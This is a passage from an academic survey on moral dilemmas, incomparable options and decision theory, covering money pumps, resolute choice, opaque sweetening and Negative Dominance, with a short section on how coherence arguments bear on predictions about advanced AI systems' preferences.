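It would follow that Nora makes both visits in each of the best lives open to her, which is impossible. Vallentyne objects to the third premise because it assumes that morality requires the best. Conee allows for a weaker version about lives that are "good enough", but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means good enough compared with the alternatives, some life will always qualify, and the argument works. If it means meeting a fixed standard, such as never breaking a promise, there may be no such life open to Nora. If there is none, it is trivially true that she makes both visits in every life that is good enough, and the contradiction disappears.

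The disagreement is therefore about morality, not logic. People will reject dilemmas if they think doing one's best is always good enough, and accept them if they think some standards stay fixed whatever the alternatives. Vallentyne concludes that Conee's argument clarifies the reasoning of those who reject dilemmas but won't convince anyone who accepts them.

Lisa Tessman (2015) gives a reason to accept fixed standards. She distinguishes negotiable moral requirements from non-negotiable ones. Some other good can compensate for failing to meet a negotiable requirement, as a later visit might compensate Nora's friend. Violating a non-negotiable requirement causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. Tessman argues that such requirements can conflict, and that when they do, the agent fails morally even if she chooses as well as anyone could.

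The disjunctive solution looks weaker here. It sounds reasonable to say that Nora ought to visit her father or her friend, but much worse to say that Sophie meets her obligations by handing over one of her children. Writers on dilemmas therefore distinguish cases like Sophie's, in which every available act is forbidden, from cases like Nora's, in which an agent has two positive duties.

Still, the terrible harm to her child doesn't show that Sophie does wrong. The child should never have had to bear it, but the guard imposed it. Tessman's side would have to reply that what a parent owes a child doesn't lapse when someone else makes it impossible to provide, which comes close to giving up "ought implies can". Donagan tries to avoid dilemmas by holding that moral rules are absolute but contain tacit conditions, so two rules that seem to conflict may not both apply. That would prevent dilemmas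 if the conditions could be stated in advance. If we add them only when a conflict appears, we are deciding that there is no dilemma without giving a reason.

### Dilemmas and incommensurable values

Moral dilemmas may arise from incommensurable values or from equally important duties. Thomas Nagel argued that morality has several sources, including utility, rights and ideals of perfection, that can't always be compared, so some conflicts among them may have no resolution. Nair notes that neither duty overrides the other if the two are equally important. Nora's promises, for example, could be alike in every respect that matters and still conflict. Marcus emphasised this possibility, and Sinnott-Armstrong's defence of dilemmas covers both kinds of case.

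Neither of Sophie's children can replace the other, so her loss would be irreparable whichever child she saved. But the children's lives could still be equally valuable. Griffin's point that we can miss what we gave up even when the ranking was clear helps to explain why we might overlook this.

If Nora's two duties were exactly equal in strength, however, a slight addition to one would make it override the other and end her dilemma. That may be true of Nora, but it is hard to believe the same of Sophie. If the guard offered to give her son a blanket if he survived, nobody would conclude that Sophie now had a clear duty to save him and did no wrong in sacrificing her daughter. A defender of dilemmas can say that the strengths of her duties are incommensurable, as the small improvement argument would suggest, or follow Tessman and say that no benefit cancels either duty, however their strengths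 compare.

Incommensurable options don't have to create a dilemma either. Nobody has a duty to become a clarinettist or a lawyer, so the musician wrongs no one by choosing one over the other. Even when two duties are incommensurable, the agent may have only a disjunctive duty to fulfil one of them. Nagel's premise leads to a dilemma only if we also assume that each duty remains binding when the other fails to override it.

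A dilemma may arise even when we can rank the options. If Sophie refuses to choose, both children will die, so naming one child is better than refusing. Tessman could accept that ranking and still hold that naming a child is a moral failure. One option may be better than another and still be wrong if wrongness depends on a standard that none of the options meets.

### What follows for an agent who declines

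An agent can coherently judge that all her options are wrong, as long as she doesn't also call one of them permissible. But this judgement won't help her choose, because it gives every option the same status. Vallentyne notes that calling an act weakly obligatory doesn't distinguish it from its alternatives. She must ask a different question, such as which wrong is less serious or which she could better make up for. If that question has no answer, her options are unranked as well as wrong.

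An agent might hope to avoid wrongdoing by doing nothing. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, argues that dilemmas are possible only if this sometimes fails. Suppose that torturing a terrorist is the only way to stop a bomb from destroying a city. If torture is absolutely wrong but allowing deaths never is, the agent should refuse to torture him, and there is no dilemma. A dilemma arises only if allowing something to happen can also be absolutely wrong.

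Opponents object that a prohibition on allowing a million deaths would depend on the number of deaths, whereas absolute prohibitions depend on the kind of act. Rajczi answers that there could be a prohibition on allowing anyone to die. This rule wouldn't depend on numbers, but it would be extraordinarily demanding, since every day people die whom others could have saved. A prohibition on allowing one's own children to die would be easier to accept, and it would still apply to Sophie.

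If every option is wrong, an agent can't avoid doing wrong by refusing to act, because refusing is also an option and may be the worst one. If refusing is permissible, then not every option is wrong, and she isn't in a dilemma.

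## Can an agent that refuses to rank be exploited?

An agent with preferential gaps leaves some options unranked, but she still has to choose between them, often more than once. The most influential objection to such gaps is that a series of choices, each reasonable on its own, can leave her with something worse than what she could have kept. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump.

### A fee for coming back

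Suppose Raz's musician already has a contract with the orchestra, A. A law firm offers to let her swap it for a contract as a lawyer, B. If she accepts, a broker will offer to get her back into the orchestra for $100, which would leave her with A−, the orchestra contract minus the fee. She knows about both offers from the start. She prefers A to A−, but she doesn't rank A against B, even as equals. A difference of $100 is too small to change that, so she doesn't rank A− against B either.

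She may swap A for B, because she doesn't prefer A. She may then swap B for A−, because she doesn't prefer B. If she does both, she ends up in the orchestra she started in, $100 poorer. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap, because any fee would make her prefer B.

Chang described this kind of pump in 1997. The musician's preferences allow the loss but don't require it, since she can keep A at the start, or take B and stay in law, without going against any of them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that the pump is a poor way to make money, because she might well stay in law, and the swindler would then have swapped contracts without collecting a fee.

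Preferences that run in a circle are more dangerous. Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She starts with the contract for the full professorship, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap to a post she prefers. After three swaps she has her first contract back and is $60 poorer.

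Even this pump fails against a professor who knows the dean's plan. She can use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and then treating each earlier choice as one between the outcomes it would lead to. She would see where the later swaps lead and stop after one.

To exploit her, the dean has to ask for the money first. He offers her the full professorship for a small fee, then the associate post, then the assistant post, and stops as soon as she accepts one. If she refused the first two offers, she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with the assistant post, and she prefers the associate post to that. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship to that, even with the fee. So she accepts the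 first offer and pays for a contract she could have kept by refusing all three.

### A pump that catches a cautious agent

In Gustafsson's forcing money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, the payment also comes first. At each of the first three nodes, the musician can accept what is offered or continue.

| Node | What she can take | If she doesn't take it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A−, the orchestra less $100 | She goes on to node 2 |
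| 2 | A−−, the orchestra less $200 | She goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B, the law firm | She goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | B−, the law firm less $100 | She keeps A, the orchestra with no fee |

She can keep A for nothing by refusing every offer. She prefers a smaller fee to a larger one for the same job, but has a gap between each orchestra contract and each law contract. Suppose she is also cautious, in that she never passes up an option if going on might bring something worse and couldn't bring anything better. Reasoning backwards, she finds:

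- **Node 4:** She has a gap between A and B−, so she might take either.
- **Node 3:** Going on would bring A or B−. B− is worse than B, and A isn't better than B, so she would take B.
- **Node 2:** Going on would bring B. She has a gap between A−− and B, so she might take either.
- **Node 1:** Going on would bring A−− or B. A−− is worse than A−, and B isn't better than A−, so she takes A−.

Her caution therefore requires her to pay $100 for a contract she could have kept for free. If small sums never lead her to rank options she couldn't rank before, the swindler can add rounds at the start, with larger fees, until she pays a large sum just to be left alone. A short-sighted agent would do better at node 1, because she would see only an offer to replace A with A− and would refuse it.

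Critics of backward induction often object that someone who has already chosen irrationally has little reason to trust herself to choose rationally later. Gustafsson avoids this problem by proceeding one node at a time. Suppose the musician could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without choosing irrationally. At node 3 she would then see that going on to node 4 was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Similar steps show that she can't reach node 3 without choosing irrationally, and then that she can't reach node 2 without doing so. Gustafsson needs to assume only that she is rational, and trusts herself, at nodes she can reach without choosing irrationally.

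### Where the caution comes from

The caution does most of the work, and Gustafsson derives it from the simple pump:

1. It is irrational to swap A for B and then B for A−, because she could have kept A.
2. If her beliefs and preferences are not irrational but a sequence of her choices is, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The swap from B to A− isn't irrational, because A is no longer available and she doesn't prefer B to A−.
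4. So the swap from A to B is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she actually goes on to do.
6. So the swap from A to B is irrational even if she would then have stayed in law.

Step 3 relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. It holds that whether an option is rational at a node doesn't depend on any part of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.

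His case against gaps also assumes that a gap that survives a small souring of one option should survive a small souring of the other, and that the pump is possible. He doesn't claim that the pump is likely, because he holds that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force someone to be irrational. Otherwise, he says, whether a person was rational would depend on luck.

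The conclusion in step 6 is hard to believe. Suppose the musician considers law no worse than music and is certain that she will stay in law. She is permitted to take the law job if no broker exists. But if a broker will later offer her the old job for a fee, she is not permitted to take the law job, even though she is certain to refuse his offer. Gustafsson recognises that this is puzzling, and suggests that we resist it because we think someone who expects to follow a rule for breaking ties would be irrational to depart from it later. That thought contradicts separability. If he is right, the case against gaps depends on separability, which many people are inclined to reject as soon as they see what it implies.

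### Remembering what you turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, a musician who follows this policy and gives up A for B will then refuse A−, because she likes it less than A, which she has turned down.

The policy also defeats Gustafsson's pump. If she refuses A− at node 1, she won't take A−− at node 2. If she refuses B at node 3, she won't take B− at node 4, so she will keep A. If she goes on from node 1, then, she can end up only with A or B. Since A is better than A− and B is no worse than A−, caution now favors refusing to pay. The pump works only if she can't rely on herself to refuse worse versions of what she has turned down.

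Thornley proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against her preferences, provided that they are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. She will go on only if she doesn't prefer X to both Y and Z. Now suppose that the policy forbids Y, because she prefers X to Y, and so requires Z, even though she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z, so she wouldn't have gone on. The proof extends to longer series of choices.

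An agent can also lose by missing an improvement. Suppose the musician can swap A for B and then B for A+, the orchestra with a higher salary. If she swaps only for things she prefers, she will refuse B and keep A, although she could have reached A+. Thornley proposes that she compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence when another leads to something she prefers. She then swaps A for B, and either trades B for A+ or keeps B.

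Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, defines both kinds of protection precisely. An agent is *unexploitable* if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The short-sighted musician may be unexploitable, but she isn't opportunistic, because she can lose $100 in the simple pump even though nothing compels her to.

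Petersen adapts a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rationality requires only that no circle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference, so rational preferences can be incomplete or even intransitive. His rule removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that the agent regards as exactly as good as one already removed. Petersen applies the rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent must choose one that wasn't worse than another of them when she chose earlier.

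An agent who follows this rule is opportunistic if she knows what each plan will bring. Petersen proves this for an agent who picks the best-looking plan at each step without asking whether she will stick to it, and for one who uses backward induction. The proof for backward induction depends on the extra tie-breaker. Without it, the agent can still miss a better outcome, because she compares only the options left at each node.

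### Does the agent end up with a ranking anyway?

These policies may remove the gaps they are supposed to protect. Once the musician has moved to law, she reliably refuses A−, just as she would if she preferred law. If every choice restricts later ones in this way, she might eventually act as if she had a complete ranking.

Petersen replies that we should distinguish the plan the musician picks from the plans she could have picked. He imagines a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone for the water. In the same way, the musician's refusal of A− follows from a plan she wasn't required to adopt.

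His reply is less complete when she meets options she had never considered, because her original plan didn't cover them. Her earlier choices may then restrict what she can do. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit, which depends on how many options are mutually unranked, and that some options always remain unranked for her. If no new options appear, the effect doesn't arise.

This shows that she hasn't acquired a preference, but people affected by her later choices may care more about what she will do than about what she might have done. An agent who settles every future choice on the first day is predictable from then on, whether or not we call her preferences complete.

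### Does it matter what she turned down?

Thornley's policy keeps the musician from losing money, but it may still seem arbitrary. At node 4, she has no preference between A and B−, so why should it matter to her that she could once have had B?

Broome argues that if she moves from the orchestra to the law firm and then pays to move back, she repudiates her earlier decision to practise law. She might have a good reason to do that, such as discovering that she hates the work. But the fact that the orchestra is no worse isn't such a reason, because it was just as true when she decided to leave.

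Nien-hê Hsieh argues that careers need continuity, so someone who alternates between law and music every few months won't get most of what makes either worthwhile. If so, the musician loses more than the broker's fee by going back to the orchestra, and she may have good reason to stay in law even though she had no more reason to choose it than to choose music. This explains why people don't usually lose money in this way. But the swindler can avoid this problem by making all his offers in one afternoon, before she has started either job, and Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible case.

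Both replies are versions of resolute choice, the view that a person may stick to a plan even though she wouldn't choose that way if she came to the decision fresh. Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps.

In one version, the agent follows her plan even when she prefers to do something else. Gustafsson says this is irrational, since her preferences already include everything she cares about. The objection doesn't apply to Thornley's policy, which never requires her to act against a preference.

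In another form, her preferences change when she adopts the plan. The musician might come to prefer law once she has chosen it, much as Chang thinks that committing to a career can give someone new reasons to pursue it. Gustafsson replies that needing to change her preferences to escape the pump is evidence against her original ones. But that doesn't follow if the original gap accurately reflected her reasons at the time and committing to law gave her a further reason.

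She could also count sticking to her plan as part of the outcome. "The orchestra less $100, after I could have kept it for free" would be a worse outcome than "the orchestra less $100". Gustafsson thinks she would then be treating a sunk cost as if it still mattered. At the broker's desk, A is no longer available, and refusing A− won't bring it back. This criticism defeats Hsieh's reply when the only difference is what she once turned down, but not when changing careers would lose her something, because that loss is still to come.

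The form closest to Thornley's policy is what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which the agent follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that his argument against gaps would fail if rationality required this, but he doubts that it does. Suppose the musician plans to keep A and reaches node 4. Her only reason for not planning to take B− was presumably that B was better, and B is no longer available, so it would be hard to explain to her what is wrong with taking B− now. Taking it will make her refusal of B at node 3 look foolish, but she can no longer change that choice.

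He is probably right about node 4. But Thornley can say that she is free to follow the policy even if she isn't rationally required to. If she knows she will follow it, she can expect to keep A, and paying for A− seems pointless. Gustafsson's derivation of caution would still imply that she is irrational to go on, because it assumes nothing about what she expects to do. To defend going on, she would have to reject one of its other steps.

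The best candidate is step 2. The musician could say that the two swaps in the simple pump are irrational as a pair, although neither is irrational alone. Gustafsson objects that a rule against the pair couldn't guide her, because she always chooses at a particular moment and does nothing wrong at any of those moments. But she can also plan. Before the first swap, she can see that one plan leads to A− and another to A, and reject the first. The rule guides her when she plans, and she then needs only the ordinary ability to carry out a plan.

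Giving up separability makes long decisions harder to solve. An agent who considers only the options still open to her can work backwards, one part of the decision at a time. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that this method fails if her choice in one part can depend on the rest. He treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes versions of it that prevent money pumps while keeping the calculations manageable.

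### Would she do better to complete her preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in her preferences might do better to fill them, even if nobody can force a loss on her. They illustrate this with two people who have to share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David prefers anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

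As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair are therefore often stuck with mushroom, even though swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would get them a pizza they both like better.

They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If one swap is more common than the other, the contract can use chance to balance them. Suppose that over many evenings John's concession would turn 20 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would turn 40 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If David's concession applies only when a coin lands heads, it will turn an average of 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. On average, the number of anchovy pizzas then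 stays the same, and 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, which both men prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same is true of any agent who prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, which is the pattern in the small improvement argument. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit herself to a more complete ranking. They also argue that if an agent's preferences don't have this pattern, a utility function can already represent them.

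Thornley objects that the gain comes from the veto rule. John and David refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy even if they know an offer of pepperoni will follow. An agent who compared whole sequences of swaps would accept both and get the pepperoni without completing her preferences. If she doesn't know the second offer is coming, she can't be blamed for missing it, and she won't learn from the loss that her preference gaps make her worse off.

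Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this problem. Their agents ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. They suggest making the agents far-sighted throughout by replacing each pizza's value with its value as something to trade, but they leave the details to later work. They also note that the combination could be realistic if a designer, natural selection or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

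Even then, completing her preferences helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Thornley imagines a short-sighted agent who has to choose between A and B in one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing B would bring a later offer of A+. In the other, choosing A would bring a later offer of B+. If she chooses A with probability p, the chance that she misses a sure improvement is

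0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Her designer gains nothing by committing her to A or to B. If an offer of A+ has a probability of 0.6 instead, committing her to B reduces the chance to 0.4, but a far-sighted agent with gaps could reduce it to zero.

Commitments can also help short-sighted agents who have no gaps in their preferences. Suppose many vegetarians are willing to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. Someone ranks all the toppings, with sausage above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom, but thinks only about the next trade. She would gain from committing herself to trade pepperoni for mushroom, because she could then trade the mushroom for sausage. The pizza argument therefore shows that short-sighted agents can benefit from planning, but does not establish that gaps hold them back.

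### Irrational, or unlikely to exist?

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose an option it considers worse than another available one. They argue that advanced systems won't make such mistakes and so will maximise expected utility.

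Thornley argues that no theorem proves this. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It does not show what happens to an agent who violates them. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict how confident an agent may be in various claims, not what she may prefer. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

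Gustafsson's book comes closer to what these writers need, since he defends each of the four axioms with an argument about exploitation. But his conclusions depend on unproved principles such as separability. His arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness at some points, so an objection to his argument for completeness weakens them too.

Showing that a preference is irrational doesn't show that advanced AI systems won't have it. Gustafsson tries to show only that the preference is irrational. His argument requires only that a possible swindler could exploit the musician, even if nobody ever will, and he says he isn't trying to show that such preferences usually have bad effects. Predicting whether AI systems will have them requires evidence about how often systems meet offers like these, how much they lose, and whether training or self-modification responds by filling the gaps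 in their preferences.

Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice don't support this prediction. Even if he is right that the musician has no good reason to care about what she turned down, she keeps her $100 if she refuses the broker. Similarly, a system that followed Thornley's policy for no good reason would be as hard to exploit as one that had a good reason, so exploitation would put no pressure on it to change.

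Wentworth and Lorell's argument has the opposite limitation. It is often easy to construct an agent with complete preferences that does as well as a given agent without them. If training favours complete preferences because they are easier or simpler to produce, advanced systems may have them even if gaps are not irrational. That would not give the musician a reason to think she has made a mistake.

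### What would settle the matter

An argument about separability that didn't depend on a prior view of gaps would help settle the dispute about rationality. Ordinary examples of loyalty to past choices are little help, because someone who keeps a promise or stays in a long career usually has a reason that still applies, so the outcomes themselves differ. A useful example would keep the outcomes the same and change only what the person had turned down. If choosing the worse version of a rejected option still seemed wrong, that would be evidence against separability. Gustafsson's appeal to sunk costs would be more convincing if the feeling disappeared once we were sure that nothing else had changed.

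Experiments could partly test the prediction about AI. Researchers could train systems with gaps on long series of trades, including some where short-sighted choices lead to losses, and then test whether a small sweetening settles choices that it didn't settle before training. They would need to compare systems that can foresee later offers with systems that can't. If the gaps closed only in the short-sighted systems, that would support Thornley. If they also closed in systems that plan well and lose nothing by keeping them, Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion would be right, though for reasons that have little to do with exploitation.

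## Does refusing to rank survive uncertainty about outcomes?

Uncertainty can cause trouble for an agent with preferential gaps even in a single choice, whereas a money pump needs a series of offers. If she compares her options by the chances they give her of getting each outcome, she may reach a different answer than if she compares what she would get in each possible case.

### Two sealed envelopes

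Caspar Hare published a puzzle of this kind in *Take the Sugar* (2010). To adapt it to Raz's musician, suppose a friend puts her orchestra contract, A, and her law contract, B, in separate envelopes, tossing a fair coin out of her sight to decide which goes in which. He then adds ten dollars to the left envelope and lets her choose one. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because she knows which envelope has the extra money but not which career it holds.

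| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | A+ | B+ |
| Right envelope | B | A |

Both envelopes give her an even chance of either career, but the left one adds ten dollars whichever career she gets. On this description, she should obviously take the left one.

But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. She has a gap between the options in either pair, so she already knows that she wouldn't prefer what is in the left envelope to what is in the right one.

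Suppose she accepts two weightings. On one, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and on the other these values are reversed. The money adds 0.5 on both.

| Weighting | Left, heads | Right, heads | Left, tails | Right, tails | Left, average | Right, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours music | 10.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Favours law | 4.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7 |

The left envelope has the higher average under both weightings, so she prefers it on the set-of-weightings model. But the weightings disagree about which envelope is better if the coin lands heads, and also if it lands tails.

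### The case for taking the money

Hare and Rabinowicz both think the agent should take the left envelope. Their verdict follows from Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely as the second to bring something she likes at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the principle with two gambles on a fair coin. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more if the coin lands tails, but anyone who likes money should still choose the first, because it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which prize.

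One of Hare's arguments relies on the same idea. He imagines a third envelope that holds B+ on heads and A+ on tails. It is better than the right envelope however the coin lands, so she should prefer it. It also gives her the same chances of getting A+ and B+ as the left envelope, so she should be indifferent between it and the left one. She should therefore prefer the left envelope to the right.

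### The case that she may take either

Miriam Schoenfield (2014) and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014) defend the opposite view. They accept versions of a principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality. On this principle, if in every state an agent may rationally have no preference for one gamble's outcome over another's, she may rationally have no preference for that gamble over the other.

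One argument for the principle appeals to what the agent would prefer if she knew more. She is certain that if she saw inside both envelopes, she wouldn't prefer the left one. It seems odd that she should be required to have a preference now that she knows she would lose on looking inside. Schoenfield adds that decision theory shouldn't require a choice that we know will bring no improvement in value. According to Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Schoenfield accuses her opponents of an "expected-value fetish".

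Her charge doesn't apply to Stochastic Dominance. As Ralf Bader has pointed out, that principle is enough to favour the left envelope, and it doesn't involve averages. Many theories that differ on how much risk to take include it.

Francis and Gustafsson also show that we can't always adopt in advance the attitudes we expect to have later. Suppose one envelope holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other holds A on heads and A+ on tails. The musician is certain that she won't be indifferent between them once she sees inside, but she should be indifferent now. Similarly, someone who may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet at all knows that one of the bets would turn out better than not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet. Defenders of Statewise Maximality therefore have to explain why the musician may adopt now a lack of preference she expects to have later, when she can't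 do the same with these other attitudes.

They can't explain it by saying that a state counts for nothing when she has a gap between the outcomes there. Consider three gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

She prefers gamble 1's outcome to gamble 2's in state 1, and has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states. If she ignored states where she has a gap, she would prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, she would prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so her preferences would form a cycle.

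Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the money. They call someone coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she doesn't care which of them comes on heads and which on tails. If the musician is coin-flip indifferent between A and B, she would be just as happy if the right envelope held A on heads and B on tails. The left envelope is better than this swapped version in both states, so she should take it.

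To show that she should be coin-flip indifferent between A and B, they bring in something worse than both in every way she cares about. Let C be unemployment. She surely doesn't care which side of the coin brings A and which brings C, or which brings B and which brings C. Now take three equally likely states again, and list what each gamble gives in order:

1. A, B, C
2. C, B, A
3. B, C, A
4. B, A, C

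Each line swaps C with one of the careers in the line before and leaves one state unchanged. The Sure-Thing Principle lets us ignore a state in which two gambles give the same outcome, so she should be indifferent between each line and the next. By transitivity, she should also be indifferent between the first line and the last. Those two lines differ only in that A and B are swapped, so she should be coin-flip indifferent between A and B too.

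A defender of Statewise Maximality could reject the Sure-Thing Principle. If she keeps both that principle and transitivity, she has to say that the musician may care which side of a fair coin brings a job and which brings unemployment. That is much harder to believe than the claim that the musician should take the money.

The most developed permissive theory, which Hare calls deferentialism and ultimately rejects, has a similar problem. It lets an agent use a different weighting in each state. The musician can favour law on heads and music on tails, so that the right envelope scores 10 both times and the left only 4.5. But Lederman points out that the same freedom would let someone turn down a coin toss in which she wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails, even though only matchsticks are at stake and she has no gap in her preferences about them. If matchsticks get a weight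 of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails, the toss averages about −0.45.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Someone can take the left envelope and still think that gambles can't be better than their prizes allow. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, states this idea as a principle:

Negative Dominance is the principle that if an agent prefers gamble F to gamble G, then she prefers some possible outcome of F to some possible outcome of G.

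The left envelope satisfies this condition because she prefers A+ to A, even though the two are never the prizes for the same coin result. Negative Dominance is therefore weaker than Statewise Maximality, and harder to give up. If an agent doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, it seems only the prizes could explain why she prefers one gamble to another.

Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble as much as the last, and the same goes for matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers her the Hard Game, in which a coin toss decides which of these trades she makes.

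By Negative Dominance, she shouldn't prefer the game to keeping what she has, because she prefers neither of its prizes. But the game brings her an average gain of one marble and one matchstick, and she would gladly accept those as a gift. Lederman uses two further principles to argue that she must prefer it:

- **Unidimensional Expectations:** if someone values both goods in Mira's way and is neutral about risk, she is indifferent between a gamble whose prizes differ in only one of the goods and a certain gain of its average.
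- **Independence:** X ≿ Y if and only if, for any gamble Z and any probability p above zero, a p chance of X and otherwise Z ≿ a p chance of Y and otherwise Z.

Write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The argument then runs:

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of an even chance of winning or losing four marbles.
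2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and a die roll that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) equal chances.
3. Improve two of the prizes, so that (−4, 0) becomes (−4, 4) and (0, −4) becomes (4, −4). She prefers the improved die roll to what she has.
4. Two prizes of the improved roll, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in marbles and average (4, −2).
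5. By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved roll and an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.
6. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, which Negative Dominance forbids.

If she keeps all three principles, she can't have both gaps. In the set-of-weightings model, both gaps remain but Negative Dominance fails. Suppose Mira accepts any weight on matchsticks from 0.2 to 0.8, with the rest on marbles. Each trade is worth between −0.8 and 2.8, depending on the weight, but the game's average value is 1 at every weight. The planner violated the principle in the same way when she preferred a coin toss between the reserve and the flats to the houses around the pond.

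The argument requires trades in opposite directions that are both unranked against what the agent has, while their average is an improvement, so it doesn't rule out every gap. It might not apply to someone who hesitated only over giving up marbles, never over giving up matchsticks. But Lederman finds it very plausible that gaps come in both directions, and the usual reason for having them, that two goods are hard to trade off, applies equally to both.

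### Two people and one coin

A related argument concerns the value of people's lives and doesn't use Independence. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine that a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incommensurable for the person who lives them. Suppose a coin toss will decide the careers of two people, Ida and Tom, and we can choose between two lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
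|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery | Ida is an artist, Tom a banker | Ida is a banker, Tom an artist |
| Matched lottery | Both are artists, and Ida earns slightly more | Both are bankers |

Their version of Negative Dominance is about which lottery is better, not which one an agent prefers. It says that one lottery isn't better than another if none of its outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. This conflicts with Personal Good, which applies when each person's chance of existing is the same in both lotteries. Under Personal Good, a lottery is at least as good overall if, for any given life, it gives each person at least as great a chance as the other lottery does of a life at least that good. It is better overall if, for some given life, it also gives someone a greater chance of a life at least that good.

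They need two assumptions besides the existence of the lotteries. The first, Incomparability Transmission, is that if two outcomes differ only in which of two lives one person leads, and those lives are incommensurable for that person, then the outcomes are incommensurable too. The second, Small Improvements, is that if an outcome is incommensurable with two others, we can make one person's life in it slightly better or slightly worse, leaving everyone else's as good as before, and it will still be incommensurable with both.

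The proof then takes four steps:

1. If both are artists, the outcome differs by one life from each outcome of the mixed lottery. The same is true if both are bankers. By Incomparability Transmission, both of these outcomes are incommensurable with both outcomes of the mixed lottery.
2. By Small Improvements, we can raise Ida's pay slightly when both are artists without changing this. (If only a small pay cut would work, a similar proof goes through.)
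3. Every outcome of the matched lottery is now incommensurable with every outcome of the mixed lottery. By Negative Dominance, the matched lottery isn't better.
4. The matched lottery gives Tom the same chances as the mixed one. It gives Ida the same chances too, except that her life as an artist is better paid. By Personal Good, the matched lottery is better.

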